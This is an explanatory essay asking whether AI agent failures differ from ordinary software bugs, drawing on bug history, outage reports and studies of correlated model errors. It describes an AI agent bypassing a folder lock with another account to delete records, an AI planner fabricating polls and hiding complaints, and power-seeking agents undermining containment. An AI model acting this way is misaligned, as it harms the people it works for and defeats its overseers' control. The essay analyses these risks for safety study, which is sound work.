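# Do Software Bugs Differ in Kind from the Failures of Goal-Directed AI?

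## What software disasters are taken to show about AI errors

Software errors have destroyed spacecraft and killed people, but none has so far done damage on the scale of a whole society. Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) infer from that record that harm should also stay limited when AI systems go wrong through honest error rather than malice. Others reply that AI agents, which are systems that take many actions by themselves to complete a task, are different. Unlike a program that crashes and stops working, an agent can be wrong about what people want and continue to work well.

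Suppose a company loses some of its customer records. In one case, a backup program halts at a date it cannot parse, and somebody notices in the morning that the night's backup is missing. In the other, an employee asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent misclassifies the old records as clutter. One folder is locked, so the agent finds another account that has permission to delete it and continues down the list. Neither case involves malice, but the backup program stops when it fails, whereas the agent fails by continuing to delete records.

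*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of agents whose environment returns errors, describes something close to the second story. Agents trained to be helpful shift from reliable work towards "a kind of unguided exploration", in which they also try harmful and unsafe actions. The word "unguided" leaves open whether an agent is trying things haphazardly after an error message, which is still fairly close to the crashing program, or finding a way around the obstacle, which is not.

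People use the word "bug" loosely to cover three things. A fault is a defect in a system, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others see. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, compares AI accidents with the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft. In that case, the fault was a missing hyphen, the error was the wrong state it produced in the guidance system, and the failure was the loss of the spacecraft. In an AI agent, the fault may lie in the training and the error in what the system has learned to pursue. The failure can then pass for good work for quite a while, which can delay repair because people mostly fix software after they have seen it fail.

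### The locality argument

People usually state only part of the inference from software to AI. The full version below is a rough reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author, and "locality argument" is only a convenient label for it.

1. Nobody aims an honest error at harm.
2. Errors without an aim spread at random.
3. Whatever spreads at random runs into barriers and burns out: each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure, and the chain ends.
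4. The mistakes of AI systems are honest errors.
5. So the mistakes of AI systems stay limited.

The argument is appealing because the world is full of locks, backups, circuit breakers and people who notice when something looks odd. An error that isn't aimed at anything is likely to run into one of these before it gets far, even if every barrier is mediocre.

The second step does not follow from the first, though, because an error can be free of any aim at *harm* and still belong to behaviour that has an aim. The storage agent aims at free disk space, not harm, and it picked the second account because that account got it past the lock. The argument requires AI mistakes to be unoptimized errors, meaning errors whose harmful effects no search or learning process selected, and calling them honest does not establish that they are.

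### Google DeepMind's case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, makes the clearest published case for a conclusion of this kind. The paper describes how to prevent "severe harm" from artificial general intelligence, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. It sorts the risks largely by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Structural risks arise among many parties, with no single one at fault. Mistakes have no adversary. The system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, but does not know that they will. For example, an agent running a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause an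 outage.

They find it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, and their reasons do not require errors to be strictly random. Where attackers are already a concern, defenders build defences to withstand deliberate attack, and these should also hold against a mistake. Where accidents are the main worry, as in industrial safety, existing precautions "suffice to significantly reduce severe risks". Settings where "a small number of non-adversarial actions could plausibly cause severe harm" are rare, so people can keep AI systems out of them. Their example is the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also point out that standard safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they grant that this partly reflects how high the bar for "severe" is.

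This is much weaker than claiming that mistakes cannot become catastrophic, and it depends on people continuing to apply the precautions to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a reason to doubt that they will. It agrees that staged deployment, testing and layered defences should significantly reduce accidents "when properly implemented", but it finds that AI developers often follow the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, where a failure is an inconvenience, rather than the norms of aviation or nuclear engineering. If that is right, past accidents were mild partly because people worked on safety, and they are a guide to AI accidents only where people do the same work for AI.

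Shah and colleagues use "short" to mean short enough that the surrounding social and technical conditions stay roughly constant. An agent could take thousands of actions in an afternoon while those conditions hardly change. A long run of competent but misguided work could therefore count as a mistake under their definition and still fall outside their point about a *small number* of actions. They do expect the potential harm from mistakes to increase significantly as systems act more on their own, partly because the systems may lack context. For example, medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an agent that sees only the digital records may decide badly.

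They name two settings in which severe harm from mistakes seems most plausible to them:

- **New technologies.** An AI system doing original research might develop something destructive without realizing it. They mention "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which an AI system might have developed without understanding the risks if scientists had not already given warning.
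- **Military use.** Here the stakes are extreme and competitive pressure is high, so people may deploy AI despite the risks.

Both exceptions are about barriers. A new organism could multiply after the system that designed it had stopped, and an arms race gives people a reason to remove precautions they would otherwise keep.

Their remedies include checking an AI system's actions before they take effect and deploying it in stages, first where little is at stake. But they attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so a major part of the remedy is to make AI systems more capable. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from harms of "misdirected competence", and puts the fear of an AI takeover in the second group. People with that fear may object to a proposal precisely because it makes systems more competent,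 so the classification matters in practice. *Agent Meltdowns* quotes a warning that more capable models "can cause greater harm" when they act on misaligned intentions, which can result from dangerous misunderstandings of a request. A more capable storage agent would be less likely to mistake customer records for clutter, but if it did, it would be better at getting past the lock.

Google's later documents keep the same division of risks. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* names four domains in which severe or significant risks are most likely to arise: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research combined with misalignment. It has no separate domain for mistakes, though Google leaves room to add domains. The framework still refers readers to the 2025 paper for mitigation methods. It doesn't revise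 the judgement about mistakes or add a new argument for it.

### Passive damage and power-seeking

The main reply predates DeepMind's paper. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that agents that plan ahead and understand their situation would by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people lose control of such agents, and the agents have bad objectives, Carlsmith expects the damage to differ from that of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, which "for all its costs, remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread and has no intelligence to use against the people containing it, whereas a power-seeking agent would be working to undermine the containment. Carlsmith adds in a note that computer viruses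 and other self-replicating things are a closer analogy than contamination, though they too lack the relevant kind of agency.

The third premise fails for this sort of agent. Barriers stop random spread because most paths run into one, so even a barrier with a single gap stops nearly everything. But an agent that can search for gaps needs only one to get through. How much protection remains depends on how well the agent searches compared with the people who built the barrier, and averages over past accidents don't measure that.

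Carlsmith accepts something close to the locality argument for AI systems that don't seek power. Such systems "may cause a lot of harm", he writes, but he gives two reasons to expect people to contain it. The power these systems already have limits what they can do, and by hypothesis they won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

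This puts Carlsmith closer to DeepMind's lead author, Rohin Shah, than their conclusions suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google, Shah said that training on tasks lasting a week or a month would by default produce systems that grab whatever earns a high score within that time. He called this "very different" from the ambitious, long-range goal that would give a system reason to take over the world. He thinks such a goal is plausible but does not expect it by default. Shah and Carlsmith both see the risk of catastrophe in agents with far-reaching aims, and both expect people to contain most lesser failures.

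The remaining dispute is over the third premise, that barriers hold, and the fourth, that the mistakes of AI agents are honest errors in the sense the argument requires. The fourth gets less attention than it should. DeepMind's category of mistakes is narrower than "honest errors". DeepMind counts a system as "knowing" anything contained in the system or its training process, so a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good counts as misaligned, not mistaken. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI planner that believes it is acting in a city's interest fabricates polls and hides complaints to get its plan adopted. Many people would call that an honest error about what citizens want, but DeepMind's reassurance about mistakes was never meant to cover it.

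In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) report on a review of a million coding-agent tasks from real use. Most flagged events did not stem from adversarial intent, and many came from misinterpretation or from "overeagerness to achieve a user's goal". This supports the fourth premise if "honest" means without malice. But overeagerness is still a way of pursuing a goal, so the errors it causes are unlikely to be randomly spread. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's recent models, covers overreach in its chapter on loss of control, where it also assesses cheating and specification gaming (meeting a target as literally stated without achieving its purpose).

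### What would count as a difference in kind

Bugs and the failures of agents are both software doing what its makers did not want, so asking whether they "differ in kind" can easily become a dispute about words. The question becomes answerable if a difference in kind means that what limited the harm in one sort of case would not limit it in the other. A crash that destroys ten spacecraft instead of one differs only in degree if the same things stop it.

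On this meaning, the answer can differ for each of the limits that together kept past software failures small. The program often stopped, the damage did not move to avoid the people repairing it, and the program could reach only the machines and accounts it had been given. Only some of these limits require the error to be aimless. Defences built against human attackers, for instance, never relied on aimlessness, so they should keep some of their value against an agent that looks for ways through them. DeepMind's second line of defence against misalignment uses this by treating the AI system as an untrusted insider.

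The storage agent falls between the cases that DeepMind and Carlsmith discuss most fully. It misunderstands what its employer wants and gets around an obstacle, but it seeks no power beyond access to the next folder. The lock would have stopped the backup program but did not stop the agent. The edge of the company's network would probably stop it, as would an employee's order to stop, if the agent obeyed.

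## Whether software errors are random

The locality argument moves from the fact that nobody aimed an error to the claim that the error spreads at random. People use "random" for at least three properties, and an error can have one without the others:

- An error is *unpredictable* if nobody knows beforehand when it will happen.
- Errors are *independent* if one of them happening doesn't change the chance of another.
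- An error is *unselected* if nothing picked it for its effects.

Rolls of a die are unselected, unpredictable and independent. A bug that crashes every copy of a program on the next 29 February is unselected, and it is unpredictable to anyone who hasn't read the code, but the crashes are not independent. A householder can't predict which night a burglar will come, but the burglar selects that night because the house is empty.

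The locality argument requires independence, because several mediocre barriers add up to a good one only if they tend to fail at different times. It also requires errors to be unselected, because otherwise they may occur exactly where a barrier has a gap. It doesn't require errors to be unpredictable, since engineers would find it easier to stop an error if they knew when it was coming.

### Worn parts and design faults

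Much of engineers' confidence in backups comes from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that parts that wear out physically fail independently, so spare parts make a machine much more reliable, but that the same conclusion "is not immediate for software". Bellovin's lecture slides *Risks of Computers* (2016) give a hardware example. The Space Shuttle carried four identical main computers, and a circuit compared their outputs. On the first drop test of the shuttle *Enterprise*, vibration broke a solder joint in one computer, and the other three worked as intended.

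Software doesn't wear out. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, and it produces an error whenever its trigger occurs. During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, the main server for the power grid's alarms failed and a backup took over, as intended. But the alarm program and its data moved to the backup together, and the backup crashed too.

A software fault can look random when it causes failures only under certain conditions. After a change to one of the space shuttle's start-up routines, there was about a 1 in 67 chance that a list would contain an entry at a crucial moment when it should have been empty. This happened before the first launch attempt and kept the backup computer from synchronizing with the other four, so NASA had to call off the attempt. Nobody had predicted the failure, although the fault was present at every start.

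Because software errors depend on triggers, trying again sometimes works. Bellovin explains that telephone switches drop any call that looks wrong, and when the caller redials, the switch's internal state has changed so much that the new call goes through. Faults with such brief triggers roughly fit the locality argument. Trying again doesn't help if the trigger is still there, as it was for the alarm server.

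### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If identical copies fail together, one remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the majority output. Engineers call this N-version programming. It works as well as its inventors hoped only if independently written programs also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program was for a simple anti-missile system that examines radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with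 those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the chance of at least two programs failing on a given case would be one minus the chance that none fails and minus the chance that exactly one does, both of which can be calculated from the programs' failure rates. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts the expected number of such cases at 127, about a tenth of the observed number.

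About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They do not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

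They also suggest that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones behind. If so, the faults in finished software are a biased sample of programmers' mistakes. This is a weak kind of selection, since the faults remain because they are hard to catch, not because anyone chose them for the harm they do.

The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not hold for other problems. According to Shape of Code, later experiments replicated the result, though the share of common faults varied.

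A small calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that three versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 runs.

| Source of the failures | At least two versions fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | about 3 in a million runs | 1 in a billion runs |
| One tenth from a shared fault, the rest independent | about 102 in a million | about 100 in a million |
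| A shared fault only | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

The middle column applies to a majority vote, which can go wrong once two versions fail. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the vote is about 34 times worse than it would be if failures were independent, though still about ten times better than a single version. The last column applies to barriers that stand one behind another, where an error gets through only if all of them fail. There the same modest amount of sharing raises the risk 100,000-fold. If someone concludes from three decent barriers that a disaster is a one-in-a-billion event, nearly all of that reassurance comes from assuming that the barriers fail independently.

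### When the specification is wrong

Separate versions of a program do not protect against a flawed specification, because every programmer who follows it will reproduce the flaw. Bellovin distinguishes such "flaws" from "bugs" and cites estimates that the specification is faulty 25–50% of the time.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a good example, although the cause of its failure had to be inferred from tests on the ground. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft when it reached Mars in December 1999, and it sent no data during its descent. Even so, the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, had little doubt about the cause in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. In tests, the sensors often gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, which on Mars would have happened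 while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software stored any signal that lasted for two readings in a row. At a height of 40 metres, it started to act on touchdown signals, and the stored one would have made it shut down the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

Sources differ on whether this was a coding error or the software correctly followed a bad specification. The JPL board describes a coding error. The software was supposed to ignore early signals, but the logic was "not properly implemented". NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) points to the specification, which never required anyone to verify that the software was immune to brief false signals. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reconciles the two accounts fairly well. Engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore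 them, but the requirement did not describe them, so the programmers did not allow for them.

On that reading, the software followed a rule close to "cut the engines once a leg has signalled touchdown", when people wanted "cut the engines once the lander is on the ground". This resembles a mistaken objective, though one could also call it a mistaken belief, since the software had recorded a landing that had not happened. But the software did not search for anything. If a line of code had cleared the stored signal at 40 metres, the engines would have kept running, and the software would not have looked for another way to shut them down.

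The checks on the lander were not independent of the fault either. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. They dropped their concern because of what the contractor told them about the software's design and testing, so their review relied on the contractor's misunderstanding. During testing, wrongly wired sensors hid the false signals, and engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting the wiring.

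### The same mistakes in different AI models

Language models also share mistakes, although they come from competing companies and their mistakes might be expected to vary more than those of students who took similar courses. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across vendors and languages, was again geometrical. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that runs through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

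Voting still helped a great deal. Trios of programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But the trios at the 95th and 99th percentiles also failed exactly 419 times. Voting seems to have prevented the failures caused by mistakes in only one program, but not those caused by the shared mistake.

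Language models also tend to make the same mistakes on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models in pairs, using only the questions that both models got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

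*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. The measure subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Scores on this measure rose as models became more capable.

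This has held up in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. Among the most advanced judges, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Using a second judge from a different company therefore added little independence. Pairing an advanced judge with a weaker, openly available one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the weaker judges made more mistakes.

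A series of barriers fails only when every barrier fails at once, and correlations between pairs can still understate how often that happens. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

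Bad answer keys probably don't explain the whole pattern of shared errors, though they could make models that agree on a correct answer look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of estimation questions. About 5.5% of the answers in the key looked doubtful, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. This doesn't rule out errors in the answer key for Chen's 17 problems.

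People make shared mistakes too, so it matters how models compare with them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three companies correlated at 0.77 on average, and it cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants if 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same pool. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Shared errors make it more likely that an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects will be rejected by the other 19 too.

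In practice, many firms would use the same model, so a systematic mistake in it would be a design fault present in every copy. The copies would not always fail together, because one model can vary between attempts. These studies mostly measure answers to fixed questions, and agents that act in different surroundings may diverge more. Still, the evidence against independence is strong enough that anyone relying on AI systems to fail independently should first measure whether they do.

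### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security deals with errors that, unlike these shared mistakes, are aimed at a goal. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that let computers identify users and approve transactions. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet one serious flaw went unnoticed for 12 years and another for 17, the latter in a protocol that Needham had co-designed. Protocols are hard to get right because an opponent may control the network. Anderson and Needham compare this to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call that machine Satan's computer and the ordinary one Murphy's, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering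 by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes random faults from an intelligent adversary who makes things fail in the worst way, "again and again".

One of their examples shows how random damage to a bank card differs from a change selected for profit. A British bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A magnet that scrambled the card would probably just have made it useless. But a criminal with the right equipment replaced the account number on his own card with somebody else's, withdrew that person's money with his own PIN, and taught others to do the same.

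A fault that several components share but nobody aimed resembles the faults of both machines. As on Satan's computer, adding another barrier of the same kind does little good, because the new barrier fails when the old one does. The timing of a fault triggered by unusual situations can also look malicious, because those are often the situations in which people most need the system to work. The Mars lander's legs, for example, unfolded only once, minutes before it needed its engines.

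In other respects the fault is accidental. It stays put while people look for it, and once they repair it, nothing searches for a replacement. Knight and Leveson found and corrected all 45 faults in their programs. Fixing the bank's protocol would have been different, because criminals could have started looking for the next weakness the same day. So the locality argument can no longer assume that errors are independent, but for ordinary bugs it can still largely assume that they are unselected. The worst case is then a large failure with a fixed cause, which people can usually repair if they survive the first occurrence.

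Anderson and Needham suggest that designing for a thoroughly wicked computer may also help people build systems that tolerate ordinary faults. This fits the Google DeepMind argument that defences built against attackers should also hold against mistakes. Such defences work against a mistake only if they do not share it. In the storage example, the lock on the folder does not depend on any judgement about whether old customer records are clutter, whereas a second copy of the same model, asked to approve the deletion, might well agree that they are.

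## When errors burn out and when they spread

The third premise of the locality argument is that a stray error burns out because each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure. Epidemiologists use the same kind of average, called R, for the number of people one patient infects. Past failures of computers and telephone networks show what makes R large or small, and whether it depends on the error being an honest one.

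### A model of spreading failures

Mathematicians call the simplest model a branching process. It starts with one failure, which causes R others on average. Each of those also causes R others on average, which makes R² in the next round, R³ in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value.

How much chains vary around this average depends on how the number of further failures varies. The figures below assume that this number follows a Poisson distribution, which suits cases where many components could each fail with a small, independent probability.

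| R | Expected total failures | Chains that end with the first failure | Chains that never die out by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | none |
| 1.5 | no finite value | 22% | 58% |

Let q be the chance that a chain of failures dies out. This happens only if every failure that the first one causes starts a chain that also dies out. If the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, then q = e^(−R(1 − q)). For R = 1.5, the solution below 1 is about 0.42, which leaves the 58% chance that the chain goes on forever.

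A chain of failures can therefore do a lot of damage before it burns out. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the expected total number of failures ten times larger, although every chain still ends. Small incidents are also weak evidence that R is low. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% of chains die out, and those average fewer than three failures each. At that R, three harmless incidents in a row would happen about 7% of the time, and the next one could still bring down the whole system.

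The model assumes that the chain starts with a single failure, that R stays constant, that failures cause further failures independently of one another, that there is always something left to fail, and that nobody intervenes. Real networks are finite, so a chain with R above 1 must eventually slow down unless components that have recovered can fail again. Real incidents violate all of the model's assumptions, sometimes in ways that make things worse.

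### Recovering switches that crashed their neighbours

On 15 January 1990, much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States stopped working properly for nine hours. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the mechanism in a trade magazine, and Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed the account on to an online digest about computer risks. The failure went roughly like this:

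1. A piece of equipment at a switch in New York developed a problem. The switch signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls and reset the equipment, which took four to six seconds.
2. The switch started to handle calls again. Under the old software, it would have announced its recovery in a separate message. In December, AT&T had installed new software on all 114 of its switches of this type, and they now treated the first call message from a switch as the sign that it had recovered.
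3. A neighbouring switch received that first message and began to update its records. When a second call message arrived during the update, the neighbour's processor could no longer make sense of its instructions and shut down.
4. The neighbour signalled that it was out of service, reset itself and started to handle calls again, which exposed the switches connected to it to the same problem.

The dangerous messages were ordinary telephone calls that arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other. Each processor had a backup, but it ran the same software, so another pair of calls could crash the backup too. *All Circuits are Busy Now* attributes the fault to one line of code, a misplaced "break" statement. Bellovin agrees that the statement was at fault but still calls the event "a systems failure". According to *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (1990), customers dialled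 148 million calls that day, and only about 56% went through.

Seese explained that the processors in AT&T's network shut down to avoid spreading the problem, but halting and restarting carried the harm to the next switch. Switches that had recovered could crash again, so the chain did not run out of switches. By contrast, halting ends the harm in the example of the backup program that stops at an unreadable date.

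AT&T's engineers stopped the chain before they corrected the software. Their standard procedures failed, so they suspended signalling traffic on backup links, according to a later analysis by BTW Media. This reduced the number of messages, so the switches could finish their updates undisturbed. The last link was clear at 11:30 that evening, and AT&T went back to the old software the next day. In the model's terms, the same fault in the same switches had an R above 1 at one message rate and below 1 at another. The new software had also run for about a month with the fault present and no collapse.

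After other telephone networks failed in June 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that federal regulators planned to ask companies for safeguards against failures spreading between parts of a network. Such safeguards lower R for undiscovered faults.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

The equipment problem in New York was over within seconds, but the failure continued all day. Bronson and colleagues described a broad class of such events in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, starts a metastable failure, and a feedback loop sustains it after the trigger is gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew this kind of problem well.

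Repeated requests are the most common feedback loop. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If an answer takes too long, the customer's software tries again, up to three attempts in all. A brief fault slows the server until nearly every answer comes too late, and it soon receives 240 requests a second. Even after somebody repairs the fault, the server stays overloaded because its answers still come too late and the customers' software keeps trying. The server can recover by itself only if demand falls to about 33 new requests a second, since three times 33 is just under 100. A server that normally received 30 would have recovered from the same fault by itself.

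*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) would describe the server with 30 requests as being in a stable state and the one with 80 as being in a vulnerable state. Operators choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database faces up to ten times the load it can handle.

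Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied a case from inside Twitter. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, which are honest errors. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly. The reports often lacked detail, so some classifications are judgement calls. Because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, the study is better evidence that these failures can be serious than that they are common.

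Retrying is usually a sensible response to a brief fault, as when a telephone switch drops a call and the caller redials. But when thousands of customers retry at once, their attempts can keep a server down. This is a problem for the locality argument, which treats safeguards as barriers to an error, because a safeguard such as retrying can stop a small error but spread a large one.

#### The AWS outage of October 2025

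AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a recent case in its Northern Virginia region. The failure began with a fault in the automation that maintains the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Three independent copies of a program applied plans for these records. One copy was unusually slow and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which had just finished its own work, was deleting outdated plans and deleted the old plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's main address record in the region empty at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to intervene.

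They restored the record at 2:25 a.m., but by then another system was failing. AWS tracks its physical servers with a manager program, which holds a "lease" on each server and must renew it every few minutes through DynamoDB. The leases had gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It does not use the word "metastable", but the pattern fits the definition because the failure continued after the trigger was gone.

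AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. All leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault was repaired.

The backlog then delayed the network settings of newly started virtual machines. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed. The checks removed it from service and put it back, and the extra work slowed the checks themselves. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal, which let all the healthy equipment return to service. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

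Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy during the outage, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. AWS had built its regions to be largely separate, so the outage mostly stayed within Northern Virginia. But Redshift, a data-analysis service, broke that separation by sending certain login checks there from every region, so some of its customers elsewhere in the world couldn't log in.

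### Millions of crashes without a chain

An error can also do great damage when R is zero. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a program meant to check such updates had a bug and let the file through. The file made the security software read beyond its allotted memory, which crashed Windows.

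CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later were unaffected, and crashed computers did not pass the file on to others. Still, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft estimated about 8.5 million devices crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it included machines at hospitals and airlines.

If an incident starts with N failures instead of one, the branching formula gives an expected total of N/(1 − R). When R is zero, the total is N, which here was in the millions because one company could write to all those computers at once. The premise was correct about chains, but that did not prevent millions of failures.

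Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The company promised to release future updates in stages, beginning with a small group of computers. A staged release limits how many computers a faulty update can crash, because people can notice the first crashes and stop the release before the rest receive the file.

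### A worm with a misjudged setting

The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, is harder to classify because its creator wanted it to spread but did not want most of the damage. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed it to use little computing time and to escape notice, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction.

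Several copies of the worm on one computer would have slowed the computer down and revealed the worm. Morris therefore made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy, and normally leave it alone if it did. He worried that administrators would protect their computers by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh positive result. But he underestimated how often the worm would check. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections in under eight hours. If each attempt had led to a positive check, the rule would have added about 32 copies.

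Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes the rule a little differently, saying that one in seven copies never checked for others. He thinks this was probably the main reason computers became overloaded. He cites estimates that the worm affected 3,000–6,000 machines, or 5–10% of the internet at the time. Many crashed or became too slow to use.

The overload also slowed efforts to stop the worm. When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but networks and computers were so busy that the message took more than a day to get through. Some administrators disconnected their computers to quarantine them, which also cut them off from the repairs others were sending.

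The worm was designed to spread, but the overload was an honest mistake, and the two are hard to separate. Without the mistake, the worm might have been a break-in that few people noticed, but the mistake's effects multiplied only because the worm was designed to copy itself.

The worm was even designed to get around one defense, a computer falsely answering that it was already infected. It also had four ways to break into a computer, and staff at Purdue University found that it had reinfected computers on which they had already repaired the mail program. But Morris had built all of this into the worm before he released it. When the Purdue staff discovered that they could block infection by putting a folder with a particular name in the right place, the worm could not search for a way around it. Within a week, most computers were back on the network.

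### What burning out depends on

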